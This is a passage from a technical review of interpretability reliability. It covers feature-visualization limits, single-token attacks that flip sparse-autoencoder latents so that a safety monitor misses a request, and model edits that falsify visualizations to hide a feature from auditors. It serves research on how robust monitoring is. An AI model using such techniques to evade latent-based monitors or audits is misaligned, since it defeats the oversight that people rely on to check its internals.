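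They estimated that comparing all the photographs in the ImageNet validation set at all 138 layers and sublayers would take about 1,800 years, so they used 10 random classes, 10 visualizations of each, and a sample of the possible pairs.

The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images.

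They accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features, so a low score in the earliest layers proves little. The middle layers, which earlier work says respond to parts of objects, provide more serious evidence. The rise near the end is less reassuring than it looks, because the optimizer directly increases the class score that those layers feed. Two images can also produce similar activations in a layer through different computations in earlier layers.

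The correlation may exaggerate the gap, however, because it compares activations position by position, so a paw in a different corner of the image counts as a mismatch. The same mismatch can occur between two cat photographs, but photographers tend to put the cat in the middle, and nothing makes the optimizer do so.

A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail only because they are outside the training distribution. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines on NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside every ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class were still more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues infer that an ordinary shift in the data can't explain the result.

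But this compares NINCO photographs only with one another, and two images from the same unfamiliar source share whatever makes them unfamiliar. A closer test would compare unfamiliar images of a class with ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that visualizations may be much further from natural images than NINCO is. If so, that would explain why the visualizations fail, but they would still be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs.

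Passing this check would be necessary but not sufficient for a visualization to be trustworthy. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, every cow in the training data stands on grass. Suppose a unit responds only to the grass, but its visualization shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The image would activate mostly the same units as a photograph of a cow, so it would pass, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Top-activating photographs pass automatically because they are natural images, yet Nanfack and colleagues put goldfish photographs into the top ten for many channels.

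### What a function's extremes reveal

The failed check applied to only one visualization method, and a better one might pass. Geirhos and colleagues therefore ask what any method could achieve if it shows only where a unit's activation is highest and lowest.

Suppose that the activation depends on a single number $x$ between 0 and 1. The viewer knows that it is lowest at $x=0$, where it equals 0, and highest at $x=1$, where it equals 1. Two small ReLU networks that fit this description are

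$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1), \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$$

The first stays at 0 until $x=0.5$ and then climbs to 1. The second has already reached 1 at $x=0.5$ and stays there. At $x=0.5$ their values are therefore 0 and 1. Whatever the viewer predicts for that point, she will be wrong by at least 0.5 about one of them. Guessing the midpoint, 0.5, already guarantees an error no larger than that, so the visualization has not improved her guarantee. (Each function has a flat stretch along which it equals its minimum or maximum. A very slight slope would make the extremes unique and hardly change the values at 0.5.)

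The general theorem covers functions of any number of inputs, with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. Let $\Phi(f)$ stand for the locations and values of the minimum and maximum of $f$. A decoder $D$ is any rule for turning this information into a prediction for every input. For every decoder and every $f$, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind, with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, for which

$$\max_x \big|\,f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\,\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{max} - f'_{min}}{2}$$

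This assumes the viewer knows both extremes exactly. In practice, the optimizer may find only a local maximum, and analysts often don't look at the minimum.

Geirhos and colleagues considered easier goals and stronger assumptions about the function. The table shows when the extremes are enough to guarantee a correct answer.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can she predict its value, exactly or within a chosen error? | Can she tell whether the value is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
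|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, or always rises or always falls | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upward) | No | No |
| It is linear and has several inputs | No | No |
| It changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is linear and has one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

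Two points determine a linear function of one input, but not of two inputs. For example, $x_1$ and $1-x_2$ are both 0 at the corner (0, 1) and both 1 at the corner (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. This example requires bounded inputs. Geirhos and colleagues note that if the inputs were unbounded, or if the optimizer penalized large ones, the maximum could reveal a linear function's weights.

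Some assumptions help but aren't enough. A convex function can't rise above the straight line between its extremes, so the viewer may be able to cut the guaranteed error from half the function's range to a quarter of it. A limit $L$ on how fast the function changes can also narrow the possibilities. In the example above, only $f(x)=x$ fits if $L=1$, but both $f_1$ and $f_2$ fit if $L=2$.

Adversarially trained networks should have a smaller $L$, but apparently not small enough to prevent manipulation. Geirhos and colleagues used silent units to give the units in one layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy fell only from 63.92% to 63.78%.

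### Guarantees and usefulness

The theorem concerns a prediction's worst error on any input, including images nobody would show the network. An analyst may accept a weaker standard. Suppose she draws a straight line between the two extremes and predicts $f(x)=x$. At $x=0.5$ she is still wrong by 0.5, whether the true function is $f_1$ or $f_2$. But her average error across all values of $x$ is 0.25, compared with 0.375 for someone who always guesses the midpoint. If she says the activation is closer to its maximum whenever $x$ is above 0.5, she is right for 75% of inputs.

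Other functions with the same extremes would make her line worse than the midpoint, so its usefulness depends on which functions networks tend to learn. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know how often training produces their counterexamples, but that it could plausibly produce something like them because they are very simple. Settling the question would require a much better theory of training than anyone has.

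Experiments with people measure usefulness more directly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for one feature map (channel) of Inception-V1 and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. With feature visualizations as references, participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With natural images that strongly activate the channel, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster. A second experiment found the same advantage for natural images, and people who knew about such networks did no better than those who didn't.

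The task was deliberately easy, since one photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom. It may also favour natural references, because they come from the same source as the photographs participants judged.

Feature visualizations helped less in a harder task. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a unit, made two copies of each, and covered a different square in each copy. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If visualizations isolate what causes the activation, as their proponents claim, they should help with this choice.

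Without reference images, crowdworkers chose correctly 60% of the time, perhaps by assuming that the main object mattered. Feature visualizations raised this to about 67%, and natural images did equally well. Combining the two gave no clear advantage.

Geirhos and colleagues see no conflict between these results and their theorem, because a person's way of reading visualizations may suit the units in one network and mislead her about other units with identical visualizations. That is logically correct, but participants in both studies did better than chance across units from many layers of a real network, so visualizations convey something about typical units there. A viewer still can't tell from the picture alone whether a particular unit is typical.

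Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the different processing paths might explain why natural images were more helpful. The suggestion is hard to assess because they checked the paths for output units, whereas the participants judged units in hidden layers.

Their theory also suggests that units with simpler behaviour should be easier to interpret. Across 84 units, those whose gradient turned less in the first steps of optimizing their visualization were somewhat easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure, how far the whole optimization strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with interpretability (0.02). They treat these results as very preliminary.

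Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and always combining them with other methods, including natural images. For example, an analyst who sees dog heads in a visualization can hypothesize that the unit detects dog heads, then measure the unit's activation on photographs with and without them. An auditor who sees no rifles in any visualization can't conclude that no unit responds to rifles.

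## Do the input-perturbation results hold for sparse autoencoders?

The attacks on saliency maps changed a photograph without changing the classifier. The equivalent attack on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) changes the input text to make different latents active, without changing the language model or the SAE. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that changing one token is often enough to do this. The result resembles the one for saliency maps, but it has a different mathematical cause, and changing a word is much cruder than changing pixels imperceptibly.

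### A latent is a value, not a gradient

The curvature argument concerned gradients, and a latent isn't a gradient. Before the activation function, latent $i$ has the value

$$a_i(x) = w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i$$

where $h(x)$ is the language model's activation vector and $w_i$ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix. This value is called the pre-activation, and a small step changes it by

$$a_i(x+\delta) - a_i(x) \approx \nabla a_i(x)\cdot\delta$$

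To first order, the change in the latents doesn't depend on the network's second derivatives. In a network with no curvature, no perturbation could alter a gradient map, but the latents would still change with the input. Theorem 1 of Dombrowski and colleagues therefore doesn't cover latents, and training a smoother network wouldn't by itself keep them from changing. These conclusions and the examples that follow are deduced from the formulas, not from experiments.

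Take a model with two inputs. The gradient of its output is (1, 0), the gradient of a latent's pre-activation is (0.6, 0.8), and the pre-activation is −0.05, so a ReLU keeps the latent off. For a step of 0.1 along (0, 1), the changes are

$$(1,0)\cdot(0,0.1) = 0, \qquad (0.6,0.8)\cdot(0,0.1) = 0.08$$

The output stays the same to first order, but the pre-activation rises to 0.03 and the latent switches on. This works for any latent that is close enough to its threshold and whose gradient isn't parallel to the output's. A dictionary with 131,000 latents probably contains many such latents.

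An attacker who must keep the model's activations nearly fixed, and not only its output, can change the latents much less. A latent's pre-activation is a linear function of $h$, so if $h$ moves by a distance $r$, the pre-activation changes by at most $\|w_i\|\,r$. If $w_i$ has length 1 and $h$ moves by 0.08, a latent with a pre-activation of −0.05 can switch on, but one at −2 can't. So when many latents change by a large amount, either the model's activations moved a lot or many latents were already close to switching.

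How abrupt the switch is depends on the activation function. With ReLU, the latent in the example goes from 0 to 0.03, which adds it to the list of active latents but hardly affects the reconstruction. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 0.5, a rise in the pre-activation from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the latent from 0 to 0.51. With TopK and $k=1$, if two latents have pre-activations of 1.00 and 0.99, a shift of 0.01 in each can turn the first off and the second on at full strength. Here the latents themselves flip, as the gradient used as the explanation did for $\max(x_1, x_2)$.

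Curvature matters again when an analyst asks how much each latent contributed to the output. A simple estimate multiplies the latent's activation by the slope of the output $y$ along its dictionary direction $d_i$:

$$z_i\,(\nabla_h y \cdot d_i)$$

The slope is a gradient through the layers above the SAE, so it can change quickly as the input changes. A latent with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.5 contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. If a perturbation changes the slope to −0.5 but leaves the activation at 2, the contribution becomes −1.0, and an analyst would conclude that the latent opposes the output it had supported. Attributions to latents can therefore fail through switching, and also in the way saliency maps do.

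### Changing the latents with one token

Li and colleagues revised *Interpretability Illusions* and published it at the EACL conference in March 2026 as *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. The revised version covers five combinations of model and SAE, using Gemma 2 with 2 or 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, and dictionaries of 16,000 to 131,000 latents. The texts are harmful requests, news headlines, film reviews, and generated sentences about art and science, with 200 pairs per setting.

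The attacker either replaces one token or adds one at the end. The edited text is followed by a short prompt, such as "The previous sentence is about", which is meant to make the model summarize the text in its activations. Li and colleagues then compare the $k$ most active latents before and after the edit:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\mathcal{I}_k(z) \cap \mathcal{I}_k(z')|}{k}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_k(z)$ is the set of those $k$ latents, and $k$ is the number of latents that the second text in the pair activates. Untargeted edits are meant to lower the overlap with the original text, and targeted edits to raise the overlap with the second, unrelated text. Other edits are meant to switch a single latent on or off. The search method is adapted from work on adversarial prompts. It uses gradients to suggest tokens and keeps the candidates that do best on the chosen measure.

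In the revised version, one token lowers the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30% and can nearly double the overlap with the unrelated text. The table gives more detailed results from the first version, for 300 news headlines.

| Goal | Llama 3 8B, token added | Llama 3 8B, token replaced | Gemma 2 9B, token added | Gemma 2 9B, token replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the overlap with the original | −82.4% | −77.8% | −85.5% | −73.6% |
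| Raise the overlap with an unrelated text | +64.5% | +26.3% | +56.2% | +24.8% |
| Switch on a latent that the unrelated text activates | 60.4% | 57.3% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| Switch off a latent that the unrelated text doesn't activate | 95.4% | 88.1% | 83.8% | 92.2% |
| Switch on one of the least active latents | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Switch off one of the most active latents | 24.0% | 27.9% | 28.1% | 29.3% |

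The first two rows show relative changes, and the other rows show how often the attack succeeded. A text overlaps completely with itself, so a drop of 82.4% leaves 17.6% of its top latents in place.

As with saliency maps, disrupting the interpretation was easier than producing a chosen one. When aimed at single latents, the attack never switched on the least active ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to dead latents, which no input activates. The attack switched off the most active latents, which probably matter most for monitoring, in only about a quarter of attempts. Li and colleagues ran everything on one GPU and expect that more computing power would make the attacks stronger.

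An attacker who doesn't have the model can craft the text on another one, but the text then has much less effect. Adding a token to the sentences about art and science lowered the overlap by 89% on Llama, while the same edited texts lowered it by only 45% on Gemma.

Li and colleagues also attacked latents with clear labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up SAE latents. One latent responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In the sentence that activates it most, a man is stabbed several times but grabs a radio, "which he hurled against a post". Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at the word "hurled". Someone searching a log for this latent would miss the edited sentence, even though it still describes the man throwing the radio.

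These are the most convincing examples, because the label implies a specific prediction, which fails after the edit. But there are only two such latents, and Li and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

### Did the model's activations change too?

If the model's activations changed as much as the latents did, the SAE may have described them correctly both before and after the attack. Results from different layers of the two models make this a serious possibility. The table uses the sentences about art and science. The targeted attacks add up to three tokens, and the untargeted attacks add one. The last column is calculated from the drops Li and colleagues report.

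| Model and layer | Overlap with an unrelated text | The same, after a targeted edit | Overlap with the original, after an untargeted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 10 | 41.7% | 57.9% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 32.4% | 56.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 30 | 21.4% | 51.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 10 | 47.2% | 64.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 36.1% | 57.9% | 17.0% |
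| Gemma 2 9B, layer 30 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 15.7% | 39.1% | 6.3% |

Two unrelated sentences share a good part of their top latents, perhaps because both are ordinary English followed by the same prompt. After an untargeted edit that adds a single token, a sentence shares fewer top latents with its original than two unrelated sentences share with each other. The edit must have moved the model's activations a long way, unless a great many latents were close to switching.

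Li and colleagues tested for this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. Each probe detected one broad property of the texts in a dataset, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. Li and colleagues then applied each probe to 600 edited texts and measured how much more often it missed the property.

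| Property | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | +2.3 points | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Business news | +1.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive review | +4.5 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Art or humanities | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

They conclude that the attacks don't substantially alter the model's internal representations. The probes can't support such a broad claim, because each one reads only one direction in the activation space. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the activations could move any distance in the other 4,095 without affecting the probe. In the two-dimensional example, a probe that reads (1, 0) would give the same classification after any step along (0, 1), however much the latent changed. Movement along the probe's own direction also leaves the classification unchanged unless the activations cross the probe's boundary.

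A more direct test would compare how far an edit moves the activations with the distance between the activations of two unrelated texts. If the edit replaced most of the top latents but moved the activations only 5% of that distance, the dictionary would be causing the instability, whereas at 80% the new latents would mostly reflect a real change in the activations.

The probes could still detect harmfulness in the model's activations while the latents changed. But the attacks were optimized to change the latents and not the probes' outputs, so this isn't a fair comparison of SAEs and probes, and it isn't enough reason for an auditor to replace her SAE with a probe.

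In the first version, Li and colleagues instead compared the model's summaries of the text before and after the edit, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether they had the same topic. The judge agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 pairs. In one example, "Radiation-LTE regulatory" is added to the end of a sentence about an artist who paints dreamscapes, and Llama's summary is still about the artist. In another, "differential geometry" and another stray word are added to the end of a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, and Gemma's summary is then about the differential geometry of curves and surfaces. The second edit changed the model's behaviour, so latents for geometry would be the correct interpretation.

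Li and colleagues report that the added tokens rarely appear in the summaries, so the statue example isn't typical. But a summary is only a few words long, and much of the model's state can change without changing the summary.

### A changed word and an invisible change

In the image experiments, the size limit on the perturbation kept people from noticing the change and ensured that the two photographs showed the same thing. A token edit can't be hidden from readers in this way. Reducing the overlap to 14% took a Korean word at the end of the headline "Peru Rebel Chief Scores Publicity Coup in Court", which anyone reading it would notice.

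Whether people can notice the change matters less here than it did for images. Li and colleagues are concerned about users who write their own prompts to evade a safety system that monitors SAE latents. There is no original to compare such a prompt with, and often no person reads the prompt. It only has to convey the request to the model while keeping the relevant latent off. However, an automatic filter could catch some of these edits by flagging improbable words, a cue that has no equivalent in a photograph that looks normal.

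It is harder to say whether a token edit preserves the meaning. Li and colleagues deal with this through an assumption. They suppose that every text $x$ has a true set of concepts, $f_c(x)$, and that the distance between two texts in meaning, $d_c$, is roughly proportional to the number of token edits between them, $d_x$:

$$L_1\, d_x(x, x') \;\le\; d_c\big(f_c(x), f_c(x')\big) \;\le\; L_2\, d_x(x, x')$$

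for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. They justify it by observing that small edits typically change the meaning only slightly.

The further apart the constants are, the less useful the assumption is. Suppose we could measure differences in meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing "The film was good" to "The film was great" might change the meaning by 0.05, and changing it to "The film was awful" might change it by 0.8. Both are one-token edits, so $L_1$ can be at most 0.05 and $L_2$ must be at least 0.8. The paraphrase "I enjoyed watching it" is four edits away and might also differ by only 0.05, which lowers $L_1$ to 0.0125. The assumption then guarantees only that a one-token edit changes the meaning by between 0.0125 and 0.8.

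Relying on what small edits typically do is also risky when an attacker chooses the edit. The attacker searches for the edit that changes the latents most, and a word that reverses the meaning or introduces a new subject is a good way to do that. A sentence of 10 to 20 tokens has little context to outweigh such a word. The probe results fit this, since the largest change for all three models was for positive reviews, where one word often decides the answer.

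Two details support Li and colleagues. They averaged the results for replaced tokens over every position in the text, so the large drops don't depend on finding the one word that carries the meaning. The inserted words in their examples are also mostly irrelevant rather than contradictory. A reader who meets "Mesozoic times" would assume a mistake and understand the rest as before. Many of these edits therefore seem to preserve meaning, if "meaning" refers to what a person would understand. But the SAE has to describe what the model computes, and a stray word may affect that more than it affects a person's understanding.

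The effect of an attack also depends on where the analyst reads the latents. Gemma and Llama compute the activations at each token from that token and the ones before it, so adding a token at the end of a text can't change the activations, or the SAE latents, at any earlier word. Adding a token works in the main experiments because the prompt that elicits the summary comes after it. Replacing a token early in the text is a more general attack, since it can affect all the words that follow. Li and colleagues found replacement more effective in the Neuronpedia tests, where the latents are read at the words themselves.

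### Synonyms and adjectives

Random noise alone displaced most of a saliency map's top pixels. To test whether SAEs have the same weakness, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini make 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap between their latents and the original's averaged 66% to 73%, depending on the model and dictionary. None of the edits switched on or off any of the individual latents the researchers had selected.

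The attack changes far more of the top latents than a harmless change does, at least on the model it was designed for. A token chosen by the search replaces 70–80% of them, while a synonym replaces about 30%. Texts crafted on the other model cause a 45% drop, which is much closer to the synonym figure. The difference is even clearer for single latents. The attack switched off the most active latents about a quarter of the time, and a synonym never did. Synonyms probably displace weaker latents near the cut-off, where small changes alter the ranking.

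Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found a similar instability using a different test from the attacks of Li and colleagues. They added adjectives to a noun and checked whether the noun kept its latents. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if the latents stand for separate concepts, "yellow" should add some without removing those for "shovel". They built 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each, placed every phrase in the sentence "This is a ...", and compared the active latents at the noun.

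The adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents. The share grew with the number of adjectives and was often higher in later layers. The broad pattern held for models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and for several kinds of SAE. With TopK, switching off latents would be unavoidable, because every new latent has to displace an old one.

In feature absorption, a specific latent, such as one for yellow tools, takes over from a general one. Bolik and colleagues consider this an incomplete explanation of the losses, because a type of SAE designed to reduce absorption gave similar results. They also doubt that overlap between dictionary directions could account for losses this large.

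They then looked at the pre-activations of the lost latents. Among those that had been active in earlier layers, around 80% were close to zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. The adjective had removed the input that activated these latents rather than adding input that suppressed them. We would expect this if thresholds were responsible, but it doesn't prove that they were. A latent that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and one that falls from 20 to 0.4 would both count as close to zero, but only the first started near a threshold of 0.5.

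Other results from the same study suggest that which latents are active isn't arbitrary. When Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 snippets of text by their shared latents, the groups often made sense, such as one containing passages about political conferences. In a separate test on categories such as birds, the overlap between latents followed the similarity of the model's activations more closely than it followed human judgements of which birds are typical. This supports the suspicion that the latents in the attacks changed partly because the model's activations did. It also casts doubt on using human judgement to decide when two sets of latents should match.

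### Smoothing and averaging

The remedies for saliency maps don't carry over directly. β-smoothing reduces curvature, which isn't the main reason that latents change. Randomized smoothing exists for language models. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026), which tests SAEs as a defence against jailbreaks, lists such methods, but they protect the model's output, not an analyst's reading of the latents.

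For future work, Li and colleagues suggest denoising SAE activations to isolate the reliable ones, and using their attacks to identify latents that an analyst should ignore. The second approach looks promising for an analyst who needs only a few latents, because the latents they tested differed widely in how easily an edit switched them off.

Averaging over noise would help with latents near a threshold. In the earlier example, the edit raised a pre-activation from −0.05 to 0.03. If an analyst measures the latent many times, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pre-activation each time, the latent is on 31% of the time before the edit and 62% after it. Its average activation rises from 0.020 to 0.057, so the sudden switch becomes a gradual increase. But the averaged code is no longer sparse, because many latents that were off now have small positive averages. SmoothGrad had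 a similar trade-off between stability and accuracy.

Averaging in this way wouldn't undo a large change. If an edit takes a latent from 2 to −0.5, the same noise almost never switches it back on. The analyst would have to vary the text instead, for instance by deleting each token in turn. In a sentence of 15 tokens, one of the 15 copies would lack the attacker's token, and a latent that the token had suppressed could become active again. She could treat a latent as present if it is active in any copy. But if a synonym can replace about 30% of the top latents, deleting a word would probably also activate latents unrelated to the attack, and she would have to distinguish those from the ones the attacker had suppressed.

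## Do the concept-vector and model-edit results hold for sparse autoencoders?

Token pushing falsified a concept activation vector (CAV) by altering the few dozen images used to compute it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without hand-picked examples of a concept such as "stripes", so it has no such set to alter. Its dictionary still depends on the training text and the random initialization, and its labels depend on which passages a person or a language model reads. Researchers have measured the effect of initialization directly. There is less evidence on the effect of the training text, and the idea that someone could falsify a dictionary by corrupting that text rests on analogy with CAVs.

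### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed, which sets the random initial weights. They then paired the latents of two dictionaries so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular.)

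Dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their latents across seeds, and dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more dictionaries reduced the proportion of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a Pythia dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries.

Many of the unshared latents had low-scoring labels, but some were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. An auditor who had trained only that other dictionary might never have seen the citation latent, so she can't conclude that the model doesn't represent a concept just because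 she finds no latent for it.

Earlier results looked more reassuring. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that their GPT-2 dictionaries were robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite figures above 90% for shared latents in such work. Those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU with a penalty on large activations, a setup that Paulo and Belrose also found more stable than TopK. Braun and colleagues' seed also determined which text samples were used for training, so drawing a new sample from the same source seems to matter little.

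A different kind of text may matter more. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cho and colleagues in which dictionaries agreed better across seeds when trained on text the language model had generated itself. Cho and colleagues argue that outside text can be partly off-distribution for the model. Their result suggests that the choice of text affects the dictionary, but not that an attacker could use that choice to insert a chosen false latent. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, so an attacker who altered a few documents would control a far smaller share of the data than Brown and Kvinge did with 40 striped images. A latent for a rare concept depends on fewer passages and might be easier to corrupt.

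### Do the unstable latents matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller, unstable group recurred in almost none. Removing unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even with four times as many removed to compensate for their lower activity. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones.

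Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't random noise, but each run divided that region differently. An analyst could therefore get a consistent answer about whether the region contains information, even though the individual latents would change.

Auditors can't assume that the most important latents are stable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they were unstable in several models. The paper ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when each latent was set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

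They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values that a few dimensions take at a few tokens. In the affected models, these values make a single direction, the first principal component or PC1, account for 93% or more of the variance. A TopK dictionary can reconstruct that direction in many ways. Suppose that the activation is (6, 0, 0). One latent with the direction (1, 0, 0) and an activation of 6 reconstructs it exactly, but so do two latents with activations of 5:

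$$5\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) + 5\,(0.6,\,-0.8,\,0) = (6,\,0,\,0)$$

Another seed might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. The first latents of the two pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.36, so neither counts as shared. Yet each looks important. For example, setting the first latent of the first pair to zero leaves (3, −4, 0), because nothing cancels the −4.

The example also suggests penalising the sum of the activations, which would favour the single latent because it needs a total of 6 while the pair needs 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing PC1 before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. In two Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top latents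 recurred without any correction.

The two GPT-2 studies conflict less than they seem to. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and stability across whole dictionaries. The latents that reconstruct PC1 are only about 1% of the total, so averages over thousands of latents may hide them, but an auditor who inspects the 50 most important latents would see almost only these.

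### Labels from the strongest examples

The same dictionary can also get different labels depending on the text used to interpret it, though the best-known evidence concerns neurons rather than latents. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences seemed to concern the meanings of song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, they had nothing to do with song titles, and a collection of books suggested a third interpretation. A survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), reports their overall result as an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

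Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. This resembles the problem with using indoor scenes as non-concept examples, where the source of the images changed what the CAV represented, except that here the neuron stays the same and only its label changes.

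A broader corpus should make the illusion less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for the neurons it studies, whose top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. But it concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text, because all its top examples would then be of that kind.

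For SAE latents, the more direct evidence comes from comparing strong and weak activations within one dataset. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a latent that activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, while its weaker activations seem to concern international conflict in general. Another latent looks like a Space Shuttle detector, but it also activates weakly on "shuttle" in an unrelated context and on "enterprise" in the name of an aircraft carrier. The paper calls this pattern common but shows only two examples. A label based on the top few passages would be too narrow for both latents.

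Interpretability methods differ in how much they guard against this. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a latent has a single meaning, and tells it to treat the most strongly activated words in each passage as the primary evidence. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses no labels. It splits a latent's activations into ten bands by strength, draws passages from a random band, and asks a language model to spot an intruder placed among them. If a latent passed this test in the top band but failed in the lower ones, a label based on the top passages would not describe its weaker activations.

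Sampling from all ten bands would also detect a label that an attacker falsified by changing a few top examples, as Nanfack and colleagues did with goldfish, but it wouldn't detect the BERT illusion, because all ten bands come from the same corpus.

### An audit that reads latents from visualizations

The closest link between the model edits and SAEs is an audit that Bareeva and colleagues imagined for their weapon detector. The auditor names an SAE's features from visualizations alone, and she misses the rifle feature because its visualization falsely shows a penguin. Bareeva and colleagues produced that picture in an experiment, but the SAE is hypothetical. A real dictionary might represent rifles with a slightly different direction from the one they edited, or divide them among several latents, and the visualizations of those latents might not all show a penguin. The experiment showed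 only that a model's owner could falsify the picture for one direction chosen in advance. The task would be harder for an owner who didn't know which directions the auditor's dictionary would contain.

The audit also leaves out the usual way of interpreting latents. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which trains SAEs on an image model, interprets each latent from the natural images that activate it most. One of its latents activates very often on gulls and similar birds, and the evidence is a set of photographs. Researchers also label text latents from real passages. Gradient Slingshots leaves responses to natural images mostly unchanged, so the false picture it produces wouldn't affect a label based on such images.

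An auditor could also switch off the supposed penguin latent on photographs of rifles. If the classifier then began to label them as weapons, she would know that the latent affected the classifier's output on rifles, whatever the visualization showed.

### Dictionaries trained before and after an edit

Whether an edit can hide a feature from an SAE depends on whether the SAE was trained before or after the edit. An auditor may have one from before the edit if the owner edited a public model for which researchers had already published an SAE. Otherwise she has to train her own on the edited model. The following example is a calculation, not an experiment.

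Suppose that a layer has the activation $h = (3, 0)$ for a text about weapons. One latent reads the direction (1, 0), so its value is 3. The next layer computes an output with the weights $w = (2, 1)$, which gives $w \cdot h = 6$. The owner now changes the weights before this layer so that every activation is rotated by 90 degrees, and rotates the later weights to match:

$$h = (3,0) \to (0,3), \qquad w = (2,1) \to (-1,2), \qquad (-1,2)\cdot(0,3) = 6$$

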